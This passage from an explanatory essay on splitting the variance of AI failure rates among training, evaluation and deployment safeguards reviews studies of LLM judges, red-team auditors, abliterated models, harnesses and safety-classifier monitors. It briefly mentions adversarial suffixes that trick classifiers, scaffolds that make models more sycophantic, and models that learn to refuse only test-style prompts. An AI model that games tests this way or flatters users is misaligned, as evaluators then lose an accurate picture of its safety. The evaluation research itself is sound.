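Adding questions shrinks every term except the last, because a strict judge is strict on all of them.

Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and then had each model judge all the answers. The variance in GPT-5.2's scores was 0.63 between questions, 0.08 between repeated answers, 0.34 between judges and 0.56 unexplained by these three. The judge accounts for 21% of the variance of a single score. Averaging one judge's scores for one answer to each of the 80 questions divides the other three terms by 80, to a total of 0.016, but leaves the judge's term at 0.34, so the judge accounts for 96% of the variance of the benchmark score.

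That 96% is a share of the uncertainty in one model's score, not of the differences between models. If the same judge scores every model, the judge's general strictness cancels out of the comparison. But judges also rank the models differently. Three of the five models came first under at least one judge. Qwen 2.5 was last in the panel's average but tied for first when it was the judge.

Rotating the judges reduces the problem without extra cost. Zhu and colleagues assign judges to answers in turn, so each judge scores the same number. With five judgements per question, a single judge chosen at random disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of repeated samples, compared with 20% for rotating judges. Rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share, since the panel's average contains it too.

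Some evaluations also use an *auditor*, a model that converses with the target model and tries to provoke failures. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) varied the target, the auditor and the judge on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. The targets were Qwen3.5 models in three sizes, each in a normal version and an "abliterated" version that no longer refuses harmful requests.

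They report *partial eta-squared* values of 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These add up to 1.05 because they aren't shares of a single total. Each one is

factor's variance / (factor's variance + residual variance),

which leaves the other factors out of the denominator. Putting all the factors in one total gives roughly 39% for the target, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge, with the rest residual. The conversion is approximate because the design isn't fully crossed. Gautam and colleagues used only auditors and judges at least as capable as the target, so the size of the target is correlated with the size of the other two.

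The results also depend on which auditors and judges the experiment includes. Adding GPT-5 in both roles lowered the target's value to 0.46, raised the auditor's to 0.39 and lowered the judge's to 0.18. Stronger auditors lowered the scores of both normal and abliterated targets. The target's share of the variance fell even though the targets hadn't changed.

### Models and harnesses

*Harness* is another word for a scaffold, especially one that lets a model carry out long tasks with tools. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, or 8,025 runs in total. The tasks ranged from calculating risk scores to resolving insurance denials. For each of four types of task, the study averaged over the tasks and then split the variance among the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. These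 parts add up to the total variance because the design is balanced.

The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance. This is much higher than the 0.5% in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, partly because averaging over tasks removes the differences between tasks from the total. Within a benchmark, the equivalent share in that paper is about half (29% for the scaffold and 19% for the interaction). It may be higher than a quarter because map-reduce handles multiple-choice questions badly.

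No harness was best for all models and tasks, and the choice of harness could make a large difference. On questions about long patient histories, the model Gemma4-26B-A4B answered 49% correctly in the ZeroClaw harness and 77% in Codex. These results measure failures to complete useful work, however, and a harness that makes a model more capable could also make it more capable of harm.

The harness mattered less in a much larger experiment. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 75% of the variance in scores, compared with 65% for the safety rates above. After adjusting for the benchmark, the estimated effects spanned 45 percentage points across models and 9 across harnesses.

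Several features of the design favour the model over the harness in this comparison. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose models of very different ability, from GPT-5.4 down to GPT-5-nano. They also compared eight models but only four harnesses, and a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. Finally, only Terminus-2 ran with every model. The other three harnesses ran only with their own developers' models, so the data show how Codex compares with Terminus-2 for GPT models but not how Codex would perform with Claude.

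### Safeguards and the runs that drop out

Few of these factors are safeguards in the usual sense. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) does vary the safeguard, using four *safety classifiers*, filters that score how harmful a request is. A classifier may become unreliable when the requests it receives change, so Leong tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of the classifier's scores shifts. The experiment crossed the four classifiers with five kinds of change, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or prompts with machine-generated suffixes that trick classifiers. Each of the 20 combinations had 40 runs.

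The outcome was delay, the number of requests between the change and the alarm, not a failure rate. For paraphrased prompts, the monitor raised the alarm after an average of 28 requests with the DeBERTa classifier and 70 with Llama Guard. For machine-generated suffixes, the averages were 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard, but the corresponding difference between the two types of classifier was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The interaction between classifier and kind of change accounted for 18.6% of the variance in delay.

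But this analysis included only the 694 runs out of 800 in which the alarm came after the change and a matching run without a change raised no alarm. The number of usable runs per combination varied from 27 to 40, so the design was no longer balanced, and the excluded runs were not missing at random. In a sensitivity analysis that allowed for this, the interaction's share fell to between 2% and 3%, so dropping about an eighth of the runs had made it look at least six times as large. A crossed design guarantees uncorrelated factors only if the analysis includes the results of all the combinations.

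### Which stage each factor stands for

The factors in these experiments correspond only loosely to training, evaluation and deployment safeguards.

| Study | Closest to training | Closest to deployment | Not a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | Model | Scaffold | Benchmark |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model, analysed separately | – | Question, judge |
| Gautam and colleagues | Target | – | Auditor, judge |
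| Wang and colleagues | Model | Harness | Type of task |
| Shi and colleagues | Model | Harness | Benchmark |
| Leong | – | Safety classifier | Kind of change in requests |

Differences between models reflect more than training, because models from different developers also vary in size and architecture, and a developer may filter requests before they reach the model. Comparing normal and abliterated models comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training, because both versions have the same size and similar abilities. Most scaffolds are designed to make models more useful. Of those that Gringras tested, only the multi-agent scaffold, which includes a critic, is designed to catch unsafe answers.

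None of the six studies has a factor for evaluation as a stage. In these experiments nobody changes a model after testing it, so a different benchmark, judge or auditor changes only the estimate of the failure rate. The 15.1% for benchmarks is therefore not evaluation's share in the sense of E.

None of these studies both crosses all three stages and measures a rate of real harm. An experiment that did so could start from one model with and without safety training, apply or omit fixes based on an evaluation, and put each version behind a weak or a strong filter. This would produce only eight systems, but measuring low failure rates takes many uses. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 100,000 uses would produce 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Eight such systems would need 800,000 uses, and the best-protected versions would need many more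 because they fail less often.

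## Estimating shares from uneven and sparse records

Crossed experiments are expensive, so an analyst who wants to compare many products usually has to rely on records of products that companies already run. In these records, most models appear with only one company's safeguards, often the developer's own. If such a product has a low failure rate, the analyst can't tell from its record whether the model is good or the safeguards are strict.

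Labour economists have the same problem with wages. A well-paid worker might earn a high wage anywhere, or might work for a firm that pays well. In *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999) tried to separate the two using records of over a million French workers at more than half a million firms. They divided pay into parts for observable characteristics, the individual, the firm and a remainder, and allowed the first three to be correlated with one another. They found that differences between individuals were a very important source of wage variation, and that differences between firms mattered less.

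### From workers and firms to models and deployers

Without the observable characteristics, the decomposition is

log wage = worker effect + firm effect + error,

Var(log wage) = Var(worker effect) + Var(firm effect) + 2 Cov(worker effect, firm effect) + Var(error).

The covariance is positive if workers who would earn high wages anywhere tend to work for firms that pay everyone well. For AI systems, ln F replaces the log wage, and the model replaces the worker. The *deployer*, the company that serves the model to users behind its own safeguards, replaces the firm. The deployer effect is D. The model effect is T + E, because the fixes that follow an evaluation stay with the model whichever company deploys it. These records therefore can't separate training from evaluation. The examples of shared models below assume identical evaluation, which leaves T as the model effect.

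An analyst can separate the two effects only through models that several deployers serve. Suppose the records contain four products:

| | Deployer 1 | Deployer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4% | – |
| Model B | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Model C | – | 0.6% |

Model B fails twice as often with deployer 2 as with deployer 1, so deployer 2's safeguards let through twice as much. With deployer 1, model C would fail in 0.3% of uses, so model A is worse than model C, even though the product built on C fails more often. If only one deployer served model B, we could double deployer 2's d and halve the h of every model it serves without changing any rate in the table, so we could not tell whether A or C was worse. For the same reason, economists compare effects only within a *connected set*, a group of firms that workers have moved between, directly or through other firms in the group.

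The method assumes that the error is unrelated to which deployer serves which model. If deployers drop the combinations that fail unusually often, the remaining records understate failure rates. The method also assumes that a deployer treats all its models alike. If every deployer instead tightens its filter for weak models, as in the compensating case, so that D = −0.4 T + D′, the method would estimate a model effect of 0.6 T and a deployer effect of D′. These effects are uncorrelated, although T and D have a correlation of −0.5. They give the right causal components for that case, but they aren't the logarithms of h and d.

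### Too few shared models

The simplest way to estimate the variances is to treat the estimated effects as if they were the true ones. Suppose that the estimate of a deployer's effect is too high by an amount e, which is unrelated to T and D. The estimated effects of its models are then too low by e, because the two must still add up to the recorded ln F. So

Var(estimated T) = Var(T) + Var(e),

Var(estimated D) = Var(D) + Var(e),

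Cov(estimated T, estimated D) = Cov(T, D) − Var(e).

In the aligned case, the true variances are 1.00 and 0.64, and the true covariance is 0.40. If Var(e) is 0.40, the estimated variances are 1.40 and 1.04 and the estimated covariance is 0, so the estimated correlation is 0 instead of 0.5. The total variance is 2.44 either way, so the error can't be detected from the model's fit.

Economists call this *limited-mobility bias*, because e is large when few workers move between firms. Suppose each recorded ln F has an error variance of 0.1. If two deployers share one model, the estimated difference between their effects has an error variance of 0.2, and with four shared models it is 0.05. But if they are connected only by a chain of four shared models, each linking one deployer to the next, the error variances add up to 0.8.

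The bias can hide a strong correlation. Borovičková and Shimer (2019), in *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms*, used a different estimator on Austrian records and found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between worker and firm types. The method of Abowd and colleagues suggested no correlation in the same data. Borovičková and Shimer also tested their estimator on artificial data with correlated types and found it accurate there.

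### The leave-out correction

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, estimate the bias and subtract it. The bias depends on how noisy each observation is and on how strongly its noise affects the component. The second part follows from the pattern of who worked where. For the first, they remove an observation y, predict it from all the others, and calculate

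estimated noise variance = y × (y − prediction without y).

This works because the prediction has the same expected value as y, and its error is unrelated to the error in y. On average, y² equals the squared expected value plus the noise variance, while y times the prediction equals only the squared expected value. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the noise variance. For example, suppose two readings of the same product give an ln F of −6.9 and −6.5, and each is used as the prediction for the other. The formula gives 2.76 for the first and −2.60 for the second. Neither figure is useful alone, but their average is 0.08, the ordinary sample variance of the two readings.

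The corrected component is then

simple estimate − sum over observations of (influence × estimated noise variance).

An earlier correction assumed that every observation was equally noisy. That would be a poor assumption for failure rates, because safer products produce fewer failures, which makes their ln F harder to measure.

Kline and colleagues applied these methods to wages in the Italian region of Veneto in 1999 and 2001. About 21% of workers changed firms, fewer than three per firm. Firms accounted for about 20% of the variance of log wages in the simple estimate, 16% with the equal-noise correction and 13% with the leave-out correction. The correlation between worker and firm effects was close to zero under the first two methods but 0.28 under the third. Noise also lowered the correlation between firm effects for older and younger workers, which was 0.54 in the simple estimate and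 nearly 0.9 after correction.

The correction works only if every effect can still be estimated after any one observation is removed, so it must exclude firms linked to the others by only one worker who changed jobs. In Veneto, this excluded about half the firms and 30% of the workers, and raised the average wage in the sample by about 5%. AI deployers that share only one model with the rest of the market would also be excluded, and they may be more or less safe than those that remain.

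Observations that share an error should be left out together rather than one at a time. When they have more than two years of data, Kline and colleagues leave out all of a worker's years at a firm together, because treating those years as independent overstates the variance of firm effects. Someone who tests a product several times with the same prompts should likewise leave out all those tests together.

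A connected set can also have a bottleneck. Among older workers in Veneto, few job moves linked a block of 51 firms, with 9.5% of employment, to the rest. This made the average difference between the two blocks hard to estimate and ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. AI markets could have a similar bottleneck if many companies serve openly available models but developers keep most of their other models to themselves.

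### Dividing the deployed rate by a raw rate

An analyst can avoid the need for shared models by measuring each model's raw harmful-output rate, h, in a separate test. Dividing the deployed rate F by h × m then gives d. But if the test overestimates h, T will be too high and D too low by the same amount, so errors in h create a spurious negative correlation between T and D.

Suppose the errors in ln h have a standard deviation of 0.5, or a factor of 1.65, and F and m are accurate. In the independent case, the estimated variances are 1.25 for T and 0.89 for D, and the estimated covariance is −0.25. The errors alone therefore produce a correlation of −0.24, which an analyst might wrongly attribute to developers putting strict safeguards around weak models. In the aligned case, the same errors reduce the estimated correlation from 0.5 to 0.14. Measuring both h and d with the same crude prompts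 biases the correlation upwards instead.

The covariance rule still gives the same variance shares on average, provided the errors are unrelated to ln F, because T, E and D still add up to ln F. The ordered components do change. In the aligned case, training's component falls from 73% to 58% if training comes first and rises from 28% to 46% if it comes last.

One remedy is to measure the raw rate on two separate samples of requests, using one measurement for T and the other to calculate d. The two estimates then have independent sampling errors, so the covariance is right on average. The leave-out method also avoids multiplying two quantities that contain the same error. A second sample doesn't help if both measurements are biased in the same way, for instance because the model has learned to refuse the type of prompt that testers use.

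### A leaderboard that depends on shared scaffolds

The same kind of sparseness affects leaderboards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 task attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two. The benchmarks and scaffolds occur in 21 pairings. Running every model in every pairing would give 1,134 combinations, but the records contain 287.

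Eleven of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. A general-purpose scaffold appears on eight of the nine benchmarks. The ninth, a web-browsing test called Online-Mind2Web, shares a scaffold only with AssistantBench. Nine models appear on every benchmark. These overlaps make it possible to distinguish, for example, a model that is good in general from one that is good only on a particular benchmark.

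The table gives the average share of each component when Hardy and colleagues refitted the decomposition with one model missing at a time.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task within a benchmark | 32.8% |
| Benchmark | 25.9% |
| Residual | 23.6% |
| Task × scaffold | 5.2% |
| Model | 3.3% |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 2.6% |
| Scaffold | 2.0% |
| Benchmark × model | 2.0% |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 1.4% |
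| Model × scaffold | 0.9% |
| Task × model | 0.4% |

The scaffold's share ranged only from 1.6% to 2.9% when different models were left out, but every refit relied on the same few scaffolds, so this narrow range doesn't show that the estimate is precise. In Hardy and colleagues' main analysis, the standard deviation of scaffold effects on the log-odds of success has a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74. Scaffold variance could therefore be almost zero or as high as 3.0. The interval for models is much narrower, from 0.52 to 1.07, and the analysis gives about even odds that models vary more than scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also warn that a statistical program can produce estimates for unconnected parts of the data by relying on assumptions instead of evidence.

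Their decomposition assumes that model and scaffold effects are independent, so it has no equivalent of the covariance between workers and firms. It can't show whether stronger models tend to run in better scaffolds. If they do, its variance components could be wrong.

Hardy and colleagues then used generalizability theory to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark would still use only two or three scaffolds. But spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They conclude that evaluators should decide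 what a score is supposed to mean, then spend their budget on reducing whatever makes that interpretation uncertain. These results concern task success, but the same problem arises with failure rates. More data on the same products won't separate the effects of models from those of deployers if too few models are shared.

### Rare failures and few developers

More data on each product reduces sampling noise, which is severe when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 uses produce one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none, which makes the estimate of ln F minus infinity. Replacing zero failures with half a failure gives a rate of 0.05%, while using a tenth of a failure gives 0.01%, a difference of 1.6 in ln F. Discarding products with no recorded failures would remove mostly the safest ones. Modeling the individual successes and failures, as Hardy and colleagues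 do, is better than taking the logarithm of each observed rate.

If there are enough failures, the sampling variance of ln F is approximately

1 / (expected number of failures).

For 1,000 uses at a failure rate of 0.1%, this formula gives a sampling variance of 1.0, although it is only a rough guide for so few failures. That is as large as the real variance of T and more than half the variance of ln F in the independent case, which is 1.89. With 10,000 uses, the sampling variance falls to 0.1, but a product with a failure rate of 0.02% would need 50,000 uses to reach the same level.

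If the analyst knows T and E and calculates D as the remainder, D includes all of this noise. In the independent case, a sampling variance of 1.0 would raise the safeguards' share of the variance from 34% to 57%, while a variance of 0.1 would raise it only to 37%.

Even with unlimited testing of each product, there would be few developers to compare. If T and D have an observed correlation of 0.5 across ten developers, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86. At the same correlation, it would take about 16 developers for the interval to exclude zero, and more than 200 to narrow it to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Testing more products from the same ten developers would help little if quality differs mainly between developers.

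This uncertainty affects some shares much more than others. With the standard deviations of the running example, training's ordered component is 45% at a correlation of −0.19 and 87% at 0.86 when training comes first, and 61% and 8% when it comes last. The covariance rule gives training 53% and 52% at the same two correlations. These figures take the standard deviations as known, but ten developers are too few to estimate those well either. If the estimated variance of T is 1.0, its 95% interval is about 0.5 to 3.3.

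### Designs that break the correlation

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by changing one stage while keeping the others fixed. If they run the same model with its safeguards on and then off, T and E cancel, and the difference in ln F is D.

For a filter that screens outputs, they can also save every harmful output that the model produces without the filter and then run the filter on those outputs. Suppose 100,000 uses produce 1,000 harmful outputs and the filter lets 100 through, so that d is 0.1. If the model had happened to produce 1,100 harmful outputs instead, about 110 would have got through and d would still be about 0.1. Sampling error in the raw rate therefore doesn't affect D, although it does when the two rates come from separate tests. This approach doesn't cover safeguards that act on users over time, such as account bans, or attackers who rewrite their prompts after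 a refusal.

Experimenters can compare deployers by serving one model through several *stacks*, the software and safeguards that surround a model. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software-repair benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point range across six leading models in the standard harness. They argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, but one model's scores in two harnesses aren't enough to compare variances. They recommend either using one harness for all models or varying both in a grid. With one harness, experimenters can rank models within it but can't measure how much scores vary between harnesses.

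A common reference model also shortens the chains between deployers. Suppose ten deployers form a chain in which each shares one model with the next, and each measured ln F has an error variance of 0.1. The estimated difference between the two ends then has an error variance of 1.8. If all ten served one reference model, the estimated difference between any two would have an error variance of 0.2. A second reference model would reduce this to 0.1 and keep every deployer connected if one test were missing, which the leave-out correction requires.

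A shared stack is useful for comparing models only if it allows their differences to show. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and the scorer checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were correct. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The study then tested seven models with each combination of two scaffolds and two scorers. Scoring the records for correctness left every model tied when the scaffold still did the work, and the real differences appeared only when the models also had to do the work themselves. Similarly, a filter that blocks everything gives every model a failure rate of zero, so the results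 can't be used to compare them.

Testing part of a grid can be enough if the effects of models and stacks add up on the logarithmic scale. Ten models and ten stacks form 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen tests can connect all the models and stacks. With 20 tests, each model can run in two stacks and each stack can hold two models, so the design stays connected if any one test is missing. That leaves only one test beyond the minimum for checking whether the effects add up. Running each model in three stacks takes 30 tests and leaves 11 for the check. At 10,000 uses per test, this takes 300,000 uses instead of a million for the full grid.

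The combinations the experimenter tests won't match those in the market, but the estimated T and D can still describe the market if the analyst knows which deployer serves which model. For example, two models in the grid might have an h of 1% and 4%, and two stacks a d of 0.05 and 0.2. The two products' failure rates differ by a factor of 16 if the weaker model is paired with the leakier stack, and are equal if the pairing is reversed.

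## What a variance share says about where to act

Suppose an analyst has overcome these problems, knows the variance shares exactly, and finds that training accounts for most of the variance in failure rates. That share alone does not show that developers should work on training first, or that the people who trained the models are to blame for the failures.

In the market where every developer buys the same filter, with a d of 0.1, and the independent case is otherwise unchanged, training accounts for 80% of the variance of ln F, evaluation for 20% and the safeguards for none. The mean failure rate is 0.19%, but without the filter it would be 1.9%. If every developer switched to a filter with a d of 0.01, the mean would fall to 0.019%, but the safeguards' share would still be zero. A regulator who divided a research budget according to the shares would therefore spend nothing on safeguards.

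A share can also fall because a policy has worked. The safeguards account for 34% of the variance in the original independent case. If a law made every developer adopt the same excellent filter, their share would drop to zero even though they would prevent more harm than before.

### Shares and achievable reductions

The mean failure rate in the original independent case is about 0.26%. The table shows how far changing one stage alone would lower it.

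| Stage | Share of Var(ln F) | Every system gets the median factor | Only worse-than-median systems do | The factor halves everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 53% | 39% | 54% | 50% |
| Evaluation | 13% | 12% | 25% | 50% |
| Deployment safeguards | 34% | 27% | 43% | 50% |

Making systems alike at a stage lowers the mean most where they differ most, so those reductions rank the stages in the same order as the variance shares. But F is a product, so halving any factor halves F. Halving m for every system would lower the mean by 50%, more than holding training at its median would, although evaluation accounts for only 13% of the variance. Whether developers can halve m depends on their testing methods and budgets, and the variance of m across today's products is poor evidence about that.

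Removing variation doesn't necessarily lower the mean. If every model had an h of 3.3%, the average in this population, 53% of the variance of ln F would disappear but the mean failure rate would stay at 0.26%. If h were 20% for every model instead, the variance would fall by the same amount and the mean failure rate would be six times as high.

When the stages are correlated, nearly equal shares can go with very different reductions. Here every system gets the median h and keeps its existing evaluation and safeguards:

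| | Training's Shapley effect for ln F | Fall in Var(ln F) | Fall in mean F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 53% | 53% | 39% |
| Aligned | 50% | 67% | 59% |
| Compensating | 51% | 18% | 10% |

In the compensating case, the weak models are already behind strict filters, so improving them prevents less harm. If developers then readjusted their safeguards for the new models, the variance would fall by 33% and the mean by 16%. The 33% is training's ordered component when training comes first, which is the right order if developers choose safeguards in response to the model.

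### Lewontin's critique

The best-known argument against basing policy on variance shares comes from genetics. The *heritability* of a trait is the fraction of its variance in a population that genetic differences account for. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen published an article that drew on the high heritability of IQ scores. Shen and Feldman explain that Lewontin first attacked Jensen for attributing the gap in IQ scores between black and white people to genes, then turned to the general problem of inferring causes from an analysis of variance.

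Lewontin argued that heritability is no guide to how well a treatment or a change of environment would work. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when the environment does. Otherwise, he wrote, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. Similarly, if all products in a market had the same evaluation and the same filter, training would account for 100% of the variance in failure rates, but a better filter would still lower every rate.

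He explains that a factor's share can be small for two reasons. The factor may have little effect on the outcome, or, like the identical filter, it may have a strong effect but hardly vary in the population. An analysis of variance gives the same result in both cases, but anyone planning an intervention needs to know which one applies.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the *norm of reaction* instead, meaning the trait that each genotype would produce in each environment. For AI systems, this would be the failure rate of each model behind each set of safeguards, including combinations that nobody sells. Lewontin plotted these norms for fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes, raised at three temperatures. Many lines crossed, so the chromosome with the best survival at one temperature was not the best at another. Similarly, one scaffold in Gringras's experiment made some models more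 sycophantic and others less.

He allowed one exception. If the effects of genes and environment simply add up, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, and an analysis of variance can recover it. The running example meets this condition on the logarithmic scale, since a filter that halves d halves the failure rate of any product. The filter's effect is therefore the same in every market, but the percentage of variance due to filters still depends on how much filters differ in each market.

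Lewontin also accepted that components of variance can help predict how selection will change a population. For AI products, this means that variance shares predict the result of a policy that removes bad products without changing how anyone builds them. If a regulator withdrew the half of all products with the highest failure rates, the average of ln F in the independent case would fall by 1.10, cutting the typical failure rate to a third. Training would account for 53% of that fall, evaluation for 13% and the safeguards for 34%, the same as their variance shares. In the correlated cases, the covariance rule gives the split.

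### Replies for a fixed population

Lewontin ended by calling on researchers to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". Several later writers accept much of his argument but disagree that the quantities are useless.

In *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, Lu and Bourrat (2022) ask what would happen if everyone in a population had the same genotype. In their invented example, plants with one genotype grow to 5, 10 and 15 units at three temperatures, and plants with another grow to 15, 20 and 25. All six combinations are equally common. Genotype accounts for 60% of the variance in height, and giving every plant the same genotype, whichever one it is, removes that 60%. The share therefore has a causal meaning when the causes are independent and their effects are additive.

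Lu and Bourrat then change the second genotype's heights to 27, 20 and 13. Genotype now accounts for 50% of the variance, but giving every plant the same genotype removes either 34% or 66% of it, depending on which genotype is chosen. The biologist Lancelot Hogben raised this problem with Fisher in the 1930s.

The same happens with the four systems used earlier to introduce interactions, where the safeguards have a first-order index of 31% for F. Giving all four systems the stricter filter would cut the variance of F by 86%, while giving them the leakier one would raise it by 24%. The index correctly gives the average of these changes, a fall of 31%, but a regulator has to choose one filter. Lewontin had warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation.

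Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, defends causal readings more broadly. He agrees that nobody can divide one person's weight between genes and environment, but thinks the variance can be divided. He argues that a result that holds only in one population can still be causal there, and that whether it holds elsewhere is an empirical question. In his view, causal claims also don't require knowledge of every possible condition, since researchers can know that eating sugar contributes to diabetes without having tested every environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that methods for estimating heritability give no information about causal mechanisms, but Egeland replies that people can learn that caffeine reduces drowsiness without knowing how it works.

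These are good replies to the claim that local results can't be causal. Egeland's positive argument is weaker. He says heritability estimates show signs of causation, one of which is that changing the genetic variance would change the trait's variance. He derives this from the formula that defines the trait's variance as a sum of genetic and environmental parts, so it rests on the model rather than on evidence from an intervention. His main argument also sets aside correlated causes and large interactions, which are usual in AI products.

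Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees with Lewontin that variance shares depend on the population and are a poor substitute for understanding how causes work, but he thinks they are meaningful to anyone who recognises what they are. He adds that medical progress can change heritability, because inherited traits may influence who takes up a new treatment.

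New safeguards can spread unevenly too. Suppose half of the products in the independent case adopt a filter that halves their d. If the products with the better-trained models adopt it, the mean failure rate falls by 8% and the variance of ln F rises by 36%. If those with the weaker models adopt it, the mean falls by 42% and the variance by 23%. Neither result follows from the safeguards' original 34% share of the variance, so a regulator would need to know which products are likely to adopt the filter.

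The defenders are right that a variance share can describe a real causal effect if the causes are independent and additive and the analyst states the population and the intervention. But that effect is a reduction in differences in failure rates. Lewontin's objection still applies when the aim is to lower the failure rate itself, or when a policy would introduce safeguards or combinations of safeguards that the current market doesn't contain.

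### Matching the measure to the decision

Saltelli (2002), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, warns that experts can rank the same factors differently if nobody has specified the purpose of the analysis. He proposes defining the purpose as a *setting*, a precise question that determines which measure to use.

In his first setting, the goal is to find the factor that would reduce the variance most if we learned its true value. The right measure is the first-order index, even when the factors are correlated. This setting suits an analyst who is uncertain about one unreleased system and can run one more study. It assumes that every factor costs the same to investigate, so an analyst with unequal costs should compare the expected reduction per unit of cost. Learning the true value of the chosen factor could still increase the variance. In the independent case, learning that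 h is 15% would make the variance of F about five times as large.

In Saltelli's second setting, the analyst looks for the smallest group of factors that, if learned, would bring the variance below a target. Ranking the factors individually can lead to the wrong group. In the compensating case, training (T) has the largest first-order index, followed by evaluation (E) and then deployment safeguards (D). Learning T and E would leave 44% of the variance, but learning T and D would leave only 23%, because knowing each helps to interpret the other. An analyst with a target of 25% should therefore compare groups directly. Iooss and Prieur note that Shapley effects don't solve this problem either, since each one includes effects that belong partly to other inputs. Training's Shapley effect here is 51%, but learning T alone would remove only 33% of the variance.

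In a separate setting, *factor fixing*, an analyst looks for factors that can be held at any value without affecting the output. *Methods and Settings for Sensitivity Analysis* shows that when the inputs are independent, a factor can be fixed this way if and only if its total index is zero. A first-order index of zero isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, the output is a sum of four indicators, each multiplied by an uncertain weight. The indicators average zero, so knowing a weight alone doesn't change the expected output, and each weight has a first-order index of zero. But the largest weight has a total index of 58%, because it determines how much its indicator affects the output. When inputs are correlated, a Shapley effect near zero is the safer test.

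A company may still need a factor in its product even if an analysis can ignore it. For example, the filter that every developer uses has a total index of zero because its use doesn't vary.

For decisions about a limit, Iooss and Prieur describe *factor mapping*, a way to find the inputs most responsible for outputs in a given range, such as failure rates above 1%. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) applies the first-order and total indices to the probability that an engineered system fails, and uses them for the same two purposes, choosing what to learn first and what to hold fixed.

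None of these measures identifies the change that would lower the failure rate most. For that, the analyst has to estimate the mean failure rate with and without each feasible change:

reduction = mean F before − mean F after.

If the aim is to reduce the number of failures, the averages should weight each product by how much people use it. The analyst can then divide each reduction by its cost. If halving h costs five times as much as halving m, evaluation is the better investment in the running example, whatever its variance share. Nuclear engineers' risk importance measures are closer to this calculation than variance shares are, but they consider only what happens if a component always works or always fails.

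Saltelli mentions a study that shifted each factor's whole distribution by 5% and ranked the factors by how much the output changed. In the running example, a 5% cut in h, m or d lowers the mean failure rate by 5%, so the three stages tie. Shifting every factor by the same percentage also doesn't account for how hard each change would be to achieve.

### Responsibility

People often look for the cause of a failure in whatever was unusual. Lu and Bourrat discuss an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a fire needs both a struck match and oxygen. We usually call the match the cause because oxygen is nearly always present, so striking a match makes a fire almost certain, while adding oxygen makes a fire likely only in the rare cases when someone strikes a match. But if the fire broke out in a chamber that engineers were supposed to keep free of oxygen, we would blame the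 person who let the oxygen in. The physical causes are the same in both cases, but whom or what we blame also depends on what people were supposed to do.

Correlated causes make such judgements harder. Egeland describes a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks and colleagues about a society that denies schooling to children with red hair. Genes for red hair would then predict low test scores, although discrimination causes the low scores. Lynch and Bourrat, in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, propose counting as genetic all the variance that genetic differences initially cause, so the effect of discrimination would count towards heritability. This rule can consistently trace where variation begins, but it would be absurd to conclude that the children's genes are at fault. Lynch (2016), in *Heritability and causal reasoning*, argues that ideas about agency influence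 people's causal judgements in such cases.

For AI systems, the norm might come from a law, a contract or a professional standard. Suppose a product has an h of 4%, an m of 0.5 and a d of 0.1, so that F is 0.2%. If the model's developer promised an h of at most 2%, the developer is responsible for the extra 0.1 percentage points. If the developer disclosed the 4% and the deployer promised to keep F below 0.1% whichever model it used, the deployer is responsible. The stage factors are the same in both cases, so any variance share calculated from them is the same too.

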